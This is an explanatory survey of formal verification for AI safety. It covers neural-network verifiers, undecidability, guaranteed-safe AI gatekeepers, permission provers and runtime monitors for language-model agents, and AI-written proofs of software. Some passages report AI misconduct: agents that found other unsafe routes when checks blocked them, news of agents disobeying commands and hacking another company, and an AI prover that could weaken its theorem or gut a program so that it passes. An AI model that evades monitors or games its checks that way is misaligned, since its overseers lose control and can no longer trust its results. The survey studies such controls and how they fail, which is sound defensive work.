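Duong, Le and Nguyen, who develop the verifier NeuralSAT, are working on a way to represent sets of values in large GPT models (*ZonoGPT*, 2026). Ladner and Althoff wrote in September 2026 that verifiers did not yet scale to a full language model. They therefore started again at each layer, from a region built around sampled activations, instead of following the whole set of possible inputs through the model. The resulting bounds hold for those regions, but the regions may not contain everything the earlier layers can produce.

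The most promising reply is to design the network, or part of it, for proof. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, modified a model of GPT-2's size by removing a normalisation step and replacing some attention heads with short programs. The task was to recognise which kind of quotation mark opens a passage and reproduce it. A path with only three connections carried it out, and an automated solver proved four properties of that path:

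- It gives the same answers as the model on the task.
- Changes that are irrelevant to the task do not affect the answer.
- Each of the three connections is necessary.
- The answer survives small changes to the model's final internal values.

The proofs cover a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The same approach worked much less well for brackets, where the model needed all 144 of its attention heads to give exact answers. Somani had first tried to find a provable circuit in the model as it was, and concluded that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

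### Further training

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. The previous section's two-ReLU example had the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and a short proof showed that y is at most 1.5. If further training multiplies the first term by 1.6, then y = 1.6 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the property is false. If training multiplies it by 1.4, the property remains true, but somebody has to prove it again. The same applies when engineers compress a network to fit on a smaller chip.

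Repeating the proof is often practical for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, because it may take only seconds. A verifier can also check a range of weights in advance, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tool NNV now handles changes to weights. In the example, if each term's multiplier can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, y is at most 1.1, so any training that stays within those limits preserves the property. But training a large network usually changes millions of weights at once, and the bounds soon become too loose to prove anything.

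The more robust solution is to prove something that does not depend on the weights. The shields described earlier restrict what a learning controller can do, so their guarantee holds however much the controller is trained, provided the shield's assumptions about the world remain true. Worn brakes, for example, can break those assumptions.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people argue that computability theory makes proofs about AI behaviour impossible in principle. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

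Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever outputs "launch". Take any program P and any input i, and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run P on i and discard whatever it outputs.
2. Output "launch".

Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program will ever output "launch". For any program P and any input, we could write a program Q that runs P on that input, discards P's output, and then outputs "launch". Q outputs "launch" exactly when P stops, so the checker could decide whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so no such checker exists. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with "harm humans" in place of "launch", and concludes that no algorithm can examine every possible program and decide whether running it would cause harm.

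The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It does not imply that any particular program is beyond proof, and people have proved many programs correct. A verifier can also answer "unknown". A regulator could require a proof and reject every system without one, although this would turn away some safe systems.

Even the general question is decidable for a fixed feed-forward network, because the network performs a set number of operations and stops. If it uses only ReLUs, enough case splitting always settles whether a linear property holds, though the problem is NP-complete, so an answer may take impractically long. The question becomes undecidable for an agent that runs a network in a loop with unlimited memory and the ability to write programs, because such an agent can imitate any computation. Real memory is finite, which makes the question decidable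 again in theory, but a single gigabyte has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so this helps little in practice.

Designers can respond by limiting the system. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, De Melo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned with a given standard, but point out that people can still build an unlimited number of systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They also recommend a design that guarantees the system will stop. The difficulty then lies in the standard, because somebody has to define "harm" or "aligned" before anyone can prove anything about it, and an innocent-looking definition can have consequences as unwelcome as the smart home's refusal to evacuate.

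### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from components to powerful AI systems as a whole. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that this is the only way to keep control of AI that is more capable than people. In their proposal, an untrusted AI searches for a proof and a small trusted program checks it, which is much easier than finding it. People therefore do not have to understand or trust the AI. They also suggest using AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

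Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

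The proof about a braking car had the same structure, with equations of motion as its world model. The new world models are more ambitious, since they might have to describe an electricity grid or the spread of a disease. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its director. The plan in 2024 was to build "gatekeepers", which check what another AI system proposes to do in a particular domain. If a gatekeeper checks each proposal before it takes effect, nobody has to prove anything about the network that made it. This avoids the problems of size and further training, but the guarantee then depends heavily on the world model.

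Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as its model is accurate. For many of the threats people fear from AI, nobody has an accurate enough model or the measurements to put into it. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces anything dangerous would require a model of what any DNA sequence might do in a human body, and biologists are nowhere near having one. A proof about a physical device can also stop holding, because somebody can tamper with the device afterwards, and only an inspection would reveal it. A better theorem prover would not solve either problem.

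One answer is that a world model can be useful without predicting everything. The braking proof covers every choice the controller may make, so nobody has to predict whether the car will accelerate. Engineers can treat other unknowns the same way, by allowing for anything within stated limits. They could prove that the DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list, which requires no model of the body. However, the machine could not make a new medicine until somebody approved it, and the approval would rest on ordinary biological evidence. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a promise that a general-purpose AI will do no harm anywhere, but much weaker against guarantees about a machine with a limited job.

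Another answer is to prove a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues include such guarantees in their framework, and world models can be probabilistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that is unsure which of several theories of the world is true. The system would estimate the danger of an action using a theory that is pessimistic but still plausible given the data, and block the action if the danger is too high. This avoids relying on a single model, but the guarantee still requires the true theory to be among the candidates.

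Probabilistic guarantees also help with large neural networks. NNV and its successor n2v offer a method based on conformal prediction, which runs the network on random inputs and uses the outputs to set a bound. After 999 random inputs, the chance that the next one gives a higher output than all of them is at most 1 in 1,000. The method doesn't analyze the network's layers, so it scales far better than proof. But the guarantee holds only if the next input comes from the same random process, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst input, or a car that moves to a city with different weather.

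A proved probability can also be too reassuring. Suppose a proof shows that, under the world model, the chance of a serious accident is at most one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall chance of an accident could then be just over 1%, ten thousand times the proved figure. Testing the model against the real world might change that number, but a tighter proof would hardly affect it.

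## What can be proved about agents built on language models?

Verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model, but they do not have to if the model's outputs pass through ordinary software before they take effect. The model in an agent only produces text that requests actions, such as reading a file, running a command or making a payment. Other software carries out these actions and can first check each request against formal rules, much as a shield checks a learning controller's choices.

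Such a check can guarantee that the actions it covers break none of its rules, but not that the agent's answers are true, its intentions are good or the rules are complete.

### Assuming the model may request anything

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) base the guarantee entirely on the software around the model. They treat the model as an oracle that may output any correctly formed action request, and they require the software to enforce the policy for every such request.

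Suppose a shop's agent can pay refunds, and the shop caps the total for each customer at £100. Let r be the total already refunded to a customer and m the amount the agent now requests, where m ≥ 0. The software applies one rule:

If r + m ≤ 100, pay m and set r := r + m. Otherwise, refuse.

The condition r ≤ 100 is an invariant. It holds at the start, when r is 0. If the software pays, the new total is r + m, which is at most 100. If it refuses, r stays the same. The proof does not depend on the language model, so it still holds if the model is retrained, if the supplier changes, or if a dishonest customer sends the agent any message at all.

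The agent can still pay a refund that nobody is owed, or pay £50 and tell the customer it paid £80. Moon and Varshney's method covers only properties that engineers can express through the modelled actions, their arguments and the software's state, which excludes whether the customer deserves the refund. Even the cap depends on the software handling one request at a time. If it handled two requests for £80 at the same moment, it might read r as 0 for both and pay the customer £160.

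*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes large gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof about the shop's actual code would close only the gap between specification and implementation.

### Comparing two permission policies

Engineers can also check an agent's permissions before it uses them. An agent that runs for days may need new permissions partway through a task, and a person reviewing each change can easily miss what a broad rule allows. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes how NVIDIA encodes an agent's permissions as formulas for an SMT solver. Watson connects this to earlier proofs at Amazon Web Services about policies for rented computers (EC2), user permissions (IAM) and file storage (S3).

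Suppose an agent may read the reports folder, and somebody proposes to let it read all folders. If a stands for the action and f for the folder, the two policies are:

- Old(a, f): a = read ∧ f = reports
- New(a, f): a = read

The engineer asks the solver for an action that satisfies the new policy and not the old one:

New(a, f) ∧ ¬Old(a, f)

Written out, this is a = read ∧ ¬(a = read ∧ f = reports), which simplifies to a = read ∧ f ≠ reports. The solver reports that the formula is satisfiable and returns a witness, for example:

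a = read, f = payroll

The reviewer can now decide whether the agent should be able to read the payroll. The opposite query, Old(a, f) ∧ ¬New(a, f), has no solution because it requires a to be both "read" and not "read". Together, the two answers prove that the new policy allows everything the old one did and more.

The solver treats the folder's name as an unknown, so its answer covers every possible folder, including ones that don't exist yet. This is most useful when policies contain patterns. Suppose the engineer narrows the new rule to folders whose names begin with "reports", intending to allow only reports-2025 and reports-2026, and asks whether the rule allows any others. The solver will find one, such as reports-salaries.

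*policy prover*, the documentation of a third-party tool, lists four ready-made queries that work the same way. One checks whether the agent can write data to a destination outside an approved list, and another checks whether it can write a file even though the main file system is read-only. If the answer is yes, the tool shows the values that make it so.

NVIDIA's policy prover compares an agent's permissions with a boundary that the operator sets. It either proves that they stay within the boundary or gives a concrete action that goes beyond it. Comparing a new policy with the old one would reveal only what has changed, so a new policy that exposes the payroll would pass if the old one already did. The prover also includes access that comes from connected services. For example, an agent's own policy may allow it only to read reports, but an email account that somebody connects for it adds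 permission to send messages.

The prover is part of OpenShell, NVIDIA's platform for running agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit access to files and networks. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents from going rogue*, the company announced the release in September 2026, after several AI agents had disobeyed commands and broken into other systems. NVIDIA said that more than 100 organisations were using the platform and that it could have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking the AI company Hugging Face. A policy proof alone cannot verify that claim, because the outcome would have depended on which permissions the operator had granted.

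A proof about a policy constrains an agent only if something enforces the policy. In OpenShell, a supervisor checks each sandbox's outgoing requests. It can let an agent use a service to read data but not to write it, and it keeps the real passwords and keys outside the sandbox.

Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open language for access policies, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable. In a more expressive language, the solver might be unable to either approve or refute some permission requests.

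### Rules enforced while the agent runs

A permission policy usually gives a fixed answer, but the right response to an action may depend on the situation. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
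- **Check:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforce:** ask the user to confirm.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer should go through without interruption, but the user may also have a friend or a new colleague called Bob. The rule separates these cases only if the code behind "is a family member" checks the recipient's account and not just the name. A programmer has to write that code, and a mistake in it can make the rule give the wrong result.

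AgentSpec can respond by asking the user, stopping the agent, carrying out an action chosen in advance, or asking a language model to re-examine the situation. The last response may be useful, but it leaves the decision to another unverified model, so no formal guarantee remains.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three collections of risky tasks. In the first, agents ran code that involved 25 types of vulnerability, and AgentSpec prevented over 90% of the unsafe runs. In the second, simulated household robots faced hazards such as fire and electric shock, and the rules eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories. The third put self-driving software in situations where it tended to break traffic laws, and the rules prevented every violation. The checks took milliseconds. These results show that people can write rules that catch known hazards, but they are weaker evidence about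 hazards the rule writers did not anticipate.

AgentSpec evaluates its rules on each action, while *VeriGuard* (2025) adds a proof about the checking code. A language model receives a description of the agent and a security request in ordinary language. It writes a policy function that decides whether to allow an action, along with formal constraints that the function should satisfy. A verifier then tries to prove that the function satisfies them, and the system revises its work if the proof fails. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If the function detects a violation, VeriGuard can block the action, end the task or work out a new plan with the agent.

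The proof guards against programming errors in the policy function. It offers less protection against misread rules, because the same misreading can affect both the function and the constraints. For example, a model might turn "do not refund a customer more than £100" into the constraint m ≤ 100 for each payment, and write a function that enforces it. The proof would succeed, but the agent could still refund the same customer £80 twice.

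### Rules about sequences of actions

The refund cap needs a running total because no single payment breaks it. Many rules for agents similarly depend on what happened earlier. An agent may need to read customer records and may also need to send email outside the company, but its owner may not want it to do the second after the first. In temporal logic, with G for "always", the rule is:

G (ReadRecords → G ¬SendOutside)

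A runtime monitor can let an agent send outside email until it reads any records, then block outside email. The monitor only needs to track whether the agent has read any records. To enforce the same rule, a policy that checks each action separately would have to completely forbid either reading records or sending outside email.

*Tether* (2026) is a policy engine with this kind of memory, and its developers checked its policy semantics with a proof tool. It monitors the agent at the operating-system level, tracking processes, files and network calls. This matters for an agent that can run programs, because one request to run a script may lead to hundreds of file operations not listed in the request.

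Blocking can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "the agent eventually deletes its temporary copy" by blocking actions, because at any point during a run the agent might still delete the copy later. Engineers can instead require the agent to delete the copy before it finishes. AgentSpec can trigger a rule when the agent is about to finish, and the rule can delete the copy itself.

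A monitor that checks one action at a time can also stop the agent at a bad point. Suppose an agent plans to cancel a customer's insurance and then buy a better policy that costs more than its spending limit. The monitor allows the cancellation and blocks the purchase, which leaves the customer uninsured even though no action the agent took broke a rule. Checking the whole plan first would have prevented this, but the agent would need a complete plan in advance, and many agents decide each step only after seeing the result of the last one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found 15 with methods that check before execution. Most of those methods need a fixed workflow.

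Software can refuse to make a payment and leave everything as it was, but a walking robot that refuses a command by stopping suddenly may fall. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, built a shield for a four-legged robot that takes its commands from a language model. They used reactive synthesis, which takes a specification and either constructs a program with an acceptable response to every possible input or reports that no such program exists. The shield therefore has a safe alternative when it rejects a command.

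*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) applies the rules earlier, while a model is still generating the robot's actions. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "stay at least half a metre from the table for the next ten seconds". The method guarantees that the generated actions satisfy the rules and does not require retraining. As with the braking car, a guarantee about future positions depends on how accurately the robot's movement is predicted.

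| Design | What the tool checks | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's policy prover | Permissions, before the agent uses them | Every action the policy could allow |
| AgentSpec | Each action, as the agent requests it | No advance proof; the software evaluates the rules |
| VeriGuard | Each action, using generated code | The code satisfies its formal constraints |
| Containment verification | Each action, using the surrounding software | The software enforces the policy whatever the model requests |
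| Tether | Each action, given earlier ones | The policy engine's own semantics |

### Safe actions and finished tasks

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, just like the robot that never moves, so a low violation rate is not enough. Dantas and colleagues use a stricter measure, the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule ÷ all tasks

Checks can block most unsafe actions and still leave agents completing few tasks safely and correctly. In one household study that Dantas and colleagues cite, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In another study, agents handled customer transactions in τ-Bench, a set of simulated service tasks. The checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and say it arose because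 agents whose actions were blocked found other unsafe routes.

A 94% block rate per action is a poor measure of safety over a whole task, because an agent can keep trying. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and each has an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may learn from each refusal, so the actual chance could differ.

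To measure how much the checks hinder the agents, the 5% figure should be compared with the same agents' safe success rate without checks, because some of those tasks would have failed anyway. Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on a single study. They rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", which means that further studies could easily produce very different numbers. When they repeated their review's search in September 2026, they found ten relevant earlier papers that the first search had missed.

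A check that covers every modelled action, like the refund rule, does not have the 6% problem, but it can still leave tasks unfinished. If a customer is owed £120, the software correctly refuses the refund, and somebody has to decide whether the agent should offer £100, ask a manager or give up.

### Translating policies into logic

All these designs need formal rules, but companies write their policies in ordinary language. Autoformalisation, in which a program translates ordinary language into formal rules, would save experts a lot of work, but it is probably the least reliable step. A mistranslated rule can pass every later check, and people may trust it more because it comes with a proof.

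The usual error is a translation that is valid but has the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) had the right meaning. PDDL describes a planning problem by its objects, starting facts, possible actions and goal. If the instruction is "take the red box to room 2 and leave the blue box where it is", a translation whose goal mentions only the red box is still valid PDDL. A planner can find a plan for it, but that plan may move the blue box out of the way and leave it in the corridor. The benchmark tests planning problems, so it is only indirect evidence about how well models translate safety policies.

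Wang and colleagues measured the problem more directly by asking o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write AgentSpec rules. For household robots, about 96 of every 100 actions the rules flagged were hazardous (95.56% precision), but the rules missed about 29 of every 100 hazards (70.96% recall). The rules also identified 87.26% of risky code and kept self-driving software within the law in five of eight scenarios, whereas the hand-written rules had prevented every violation. Current models are much stronger than o1 and would probably do better. The missed hazards are still worrying because, unlike a false alarm, a missing rule goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

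Wang and colleagues intend users to review and approve generated rules. But people can approve every line of a specification without seeing what it implies, as in the case of the smart home that would not evacuate its residents. Users therefore need examples of what the rules allow and forbid, which the solver that compares permission policies can supply. With two simple queries, it can check whether the rules allow any action and whether they forbid any, since a rule that allows everything or nothing is almost certainly a mistranslation.

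Engineers can also ask for two independent translations and have the solver look for a case where they differ. Suppose the policy is "do not delete files without asking". Two models might produce:

- A: Delete → Asked
- B: Delete → (Asked ∧ Approved)

The solver searches for a situation that A allows and B forbids. It finds one in which the agent asks to delete the file, the user says no, and the agent deletes it anyway. Almost anyone who sees that case will choose B, even without knowing formal logic.

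This method finds only disagreements between translations. If overwriting a file doesn't count as deleting it in either translation, the solver finds none, so a person still has to check the agent's list of actions and decide which ones the word "delete" was meant to cover.

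## What changes when AI systems write the proofs?

Much of the assurance about an agent comes from ordinary software around it, such as the code that enforces a refund cap. Until recently, proving such code correct took experts years. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, which took roughly two person-years to build and 20 to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, one person verifies about two lines per working day. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Few organisations could afford this, so most software went unverified.

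In 2026 AI systems began to write such proofs in bulk. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. A presentation by Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. A short program called a fuzz harness passes each input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the harnesses into theorems:

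1. A compiler combines a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors, adding checks that make the program crash on any invalid memory access.
2. A tool combines this program with mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program finishes without crashing on every input under 64 MB.
3. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, whose trusted core checks it.
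4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the tool generates a new statement for the repaired version.

The project covered 239 harnesses. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One bug, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). OpenNET adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows its published standard, a much stronger property than not crashing.

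The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other processors, so the machine code they run differs from the code in the proofs.

Lim and colleagues object that nobody wrote the harnesses as specifications. Their invented example is a library that reads a block of data piece by piece. Each read should copy no more than the data that remains, but the library mistakenly compares the request with the size of the whole block. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so a proof that it never crashes is correct even though the library is unsafe.

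For 29 of the real libraries, the harnesses used 22.1% of the available functions on average. Lim and colleagues built new harnesses that turn each input into some permitted sequence of calls, and these reach 89.3%. Testing with the new harnesses exposed new bugs, but proving them crash-free is harder because the proof needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls. In the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. Real libraries need far more complicated invariants. The group has released its harnesses as open challenges.

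### Signal's encryption code

In November Google DeepMind announced proofs about the messaging service Signal (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*). Its system, AlphaProof Code, is a team of AI agents that works in Lean. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, list four properties that the agents proved for the machine code of libsignal, Signal's encryption library:

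- **Handshake secrecy:** outsiders cannot learn the key that two people agree on at the start.
- **Authentication:** each person is communicating with the person they think they are.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become secure again.

These properties are much closer to what users want than "the program does not crash". The proofs have about 6.5 million lines, although the announcement's summary gives only "over three million". They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, which is three times as long as seL4's own code.

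The proofs cover only a test program for one-to-one messaging, which does not use all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proofs leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The work found no new flaws in the parts it covered.

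### Why people can trust a proof from an untrusted AI

A language model may write a proof that looks right but contains a false step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this does no harm, because the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. In the proof about the robot with one sensor, line 5 concluded from lines 1 and 3 that the sensor reads clear. If an AI system cited the same lines but concluded that the sensor does not read clear, the checker would reject the step, because it applies the same fixed rules of logic no matter who wrote the proof.

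Letting an AI write the proofs works only if it cannot change what it has to prove. Otherwise, it could weaken the theorem, add a convenient axiom, or rewrite the program to do nothing so that it never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem's system penalises changes to a library, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logs every change for audit. Comparator, a tool for Lean, rejects proofs that alter the theorem or use non-standard axioms.

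The AI can safely write intermediate claims as well as proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) explains that this cannot weaken the final result as long as people keep the top-level specification fixed. If an intermediate claim is too weak, the proof of the top-level claim fails.

Three things still need trust:

- **The checker.** de Moura, who created Lean, notes that it has several independent kernels, so a user can check one proof with more than one program. This matters more with AI authors, which can try a great many proofs and might stumble on a bug in a kernel that accepts a false one.
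- **The model of the machine or language.** Proving properties of compiled code removes the compiler from the list, but the description of the processor and operating system remains.
- **The specification.** The checker confirms that the theorem is true, but cannot tell whether it is the theorem people wanted.

For these reasons, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the proven properties instead. The risk grows when an AI system also writes the model of the software. In a test described in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a real database, and got essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100% on syntax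 but only about 46% on agreement with the real software. Mechanical translators are safer because fixing one faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it.

### Specifications that mean nothing

Suppose somebody asks an AI system for a program that returns the largest number in a list, and the system writes both the program and the specification:

- Specification: result ≥ 0
- Program: return 0

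Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and the proof is immediate because 0 ≥ 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, however, 0 is the wrong answer. A useful specification would require the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every number in it. This example is based on one in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026).

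An impossible premise is harder to spot. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator wrote the statement in Lean with x as a whole number. Since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, no whole number gives 5. The premise is never true, which makes the whole statement true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A safety rule can also be true only because its condition is never met, as may have happened with the inspection robot's stopping rule.

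Vempaty and colleagues showed that a high acceptance rate can reveal little about whether programs are correct. They used Claude Opus 4.7 with a published method for writing programs in Dafny, running it ten times on each of 164 simple coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% stated no property of the output, and only 1.9% stated one that referred to a separately defined specification. The remaining 3.4% may contain good properties written another way, and the method's instructions did not ask for any. But a reader who saw "99.1% verified" would probably assume that Dafny had proved the answers right. The team's own system requires every program to refer to a specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

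Two easy checks catch many of these faults. An engineer can use a solver to look for a case that satisfies the premises. If none exists, the theorem never applies. The engineer can also test the specification on wrong answers. If it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, it is too weak. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) treats the coding agent as unreliable and adds tests with known answers and trials against independent programs, because these can catch faults that the proof does not cover.

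None of these checks can establish that the specification includes everything people care about. People still have to judge that, and I expect it to take most of the human effort in verification as proofs become easier to produce.

### Where agents still fail

In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) tested proof writing separately from specification writing. They collected 159 Rust programs, translated them mechanically into Lean and wrote each specification by hand. Eight AI agents then tried to prove that the programs meet their specifications, and most had 100 tool calls per program. The table shows four of the agents.

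| Agent | 93 smaller programs | 66 larger programs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2% | 50.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.8% | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.2% | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Agents have verified whole libraries, but they fail on half of the larger programs in AutoSpec, which average only 289 lines. One reason is that AutoSpec requires proof that the program computes the right answer, which is usually much harder to prove than the absence of crashes. The limit on tool calls also lowers the scores. The gap between the two Claude models suggests that scores may soon rise.

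Loops and recursion cause much of the difficulty, because the agent has to find an invariant. In the successful proofs by Opus 5.5, the largest 10% of theorems took up almost half of the proof steps, and most of those theorems concerned loops, recursion or invariants. Programs that work on graphs, such as route finders, were especially hard. Opus 5.5 proved 17 of 34, GPT-6 Sol proved two, and the other six agents proved none.

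Agents also lose time searching unfamiliar proof libraries. When Li and Wang gave the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a guide to the relevant library and some proof templates, the number of programs it proved rose from 17 to 51, though it still proved none of the graph programs.

AutoSpec replaces the computer's rounded decimals with exact numbers, so its proofs do not cover rounding errors. That would matter for a vehicle's controller, which calculates with measured distances and speeds.

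### What autonomous systems gain

Several of the proofs described earlier, including those about the robot governor's rule and the braking car, cover a definition or a model rather than the running code. With AI agents, it takes much less work to extend these proofs to the running code, especially for monitors and permission checks, which are often small and have clear specifications.

Engineers can do the same for the interfaces around a language model. *PerMIT* (2026) presents a memory system for language-model agents, with integrity theorems in Lean that hold for any agent strategy and any attack within the paper's model. Some of its other results, including its probability bounds, still have proofs only on paper. For physical machines, Wang, Farrell and colleagues combined a language model with a program verifier to check requirements for nine Lockheed Martin systems in *Supporting Formal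 Software Verification with Large Language Models*.

Proofs about vehicles and robots also need better machine models. The model Anthropic and Theorem used covers a single-threaded program, while a robot usually runs several programs at once and has to respond to its sensors within fixed time limits. People would have to extend the model and test it against real hardware before an agent's proofs could cover such a system.

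Learned components gain less from AI-written proofs. AI can help build better neural-network verifiers, as the mostly AI-written Vibecheck shows, but a better prover does not supply the missing formal definition of a pedestrian. An AI system might prove a car's braking code correct down to the machine instructions, and the car could still hit someone its camera network missed.

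## How do the TPTP library and the CASC competition measure progress in theorem proving?

Since the 1990s, automated theorem provers have been tested on a shared library of problems, TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), and in a yearly competition, CASC (the CADE ATP System Competition). Geoff Sutcliffe, a computer scientist at the University of Miami, runs both. The results matter to anyone who wants a robot to act only once a prover has shown that the action is permissible, because such a robot is useful only if provers usually succeed in the time available.

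### A common language

TPTP holds roughly 25,000 problems, from fields that include algebra, set theory and software verification. Each problem is a text file with some axioms and usually a conjecture. Most provers can read the format, so a user can write a problem once and try it on many of them. The background section's robot-and-person example takes three lines:

```
fof(controller, axiom, ! [T] : (go(T) => clear(T))).
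fof(assumption, axiom, ! [T] : (near(T) => ~ clear(T))).
fof(specification, conjecture, ! [T] : ~ (go(T) & near(T))).
```

Each line gives the type of logic ("fof" means first-order form), a name, a role and a formula. The symbols `! [T]` mean "for every T", `=>` means "if … then", `~` means "not" and `&` means "and".

Provers also report their results with standard labels, called the SZS ontology.

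| Label | Meaning | When it applies to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The conjecture follows from the axioms | With the three lines above |
| CounterSatisfiable | The axioms can be true while the conjecture is false | Without the assumption about the sensor |
| ContradictoryAxioms | The axioms contradict each other | With added axioms that the sensor always reads clear and a person is near at noon |
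| GaveUp or Timeout | The prover reached no conclusion | Whenever the search fails |

Another program can act on these labels. For example, a robot's governor could allow an action only if the prover returns "Theorem". But a prover may also return "Theorem" when the axioms are contradictory, so the governor's designers need a separate check that the axioms are consistent.

### Difficulty ratings

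TPTP rates each problem from 0.00 (easy) to 1.00 (unsolved) by the share of leading provers that fail to solve it:

rating = leading provers that fail ÷ all leading provers

A prover counts as leading unless another one solves everything it solves and more. If three of ten leading provers solve a problem, its rating is 0.70. If six of the ten solve it a year later, the rating falls to 0.40. The problem has not changed, so the fall is evidence that provers have improved. A fall from 1.00 is especially good evidence, because it means some prover has solved a problem that none could solve before.

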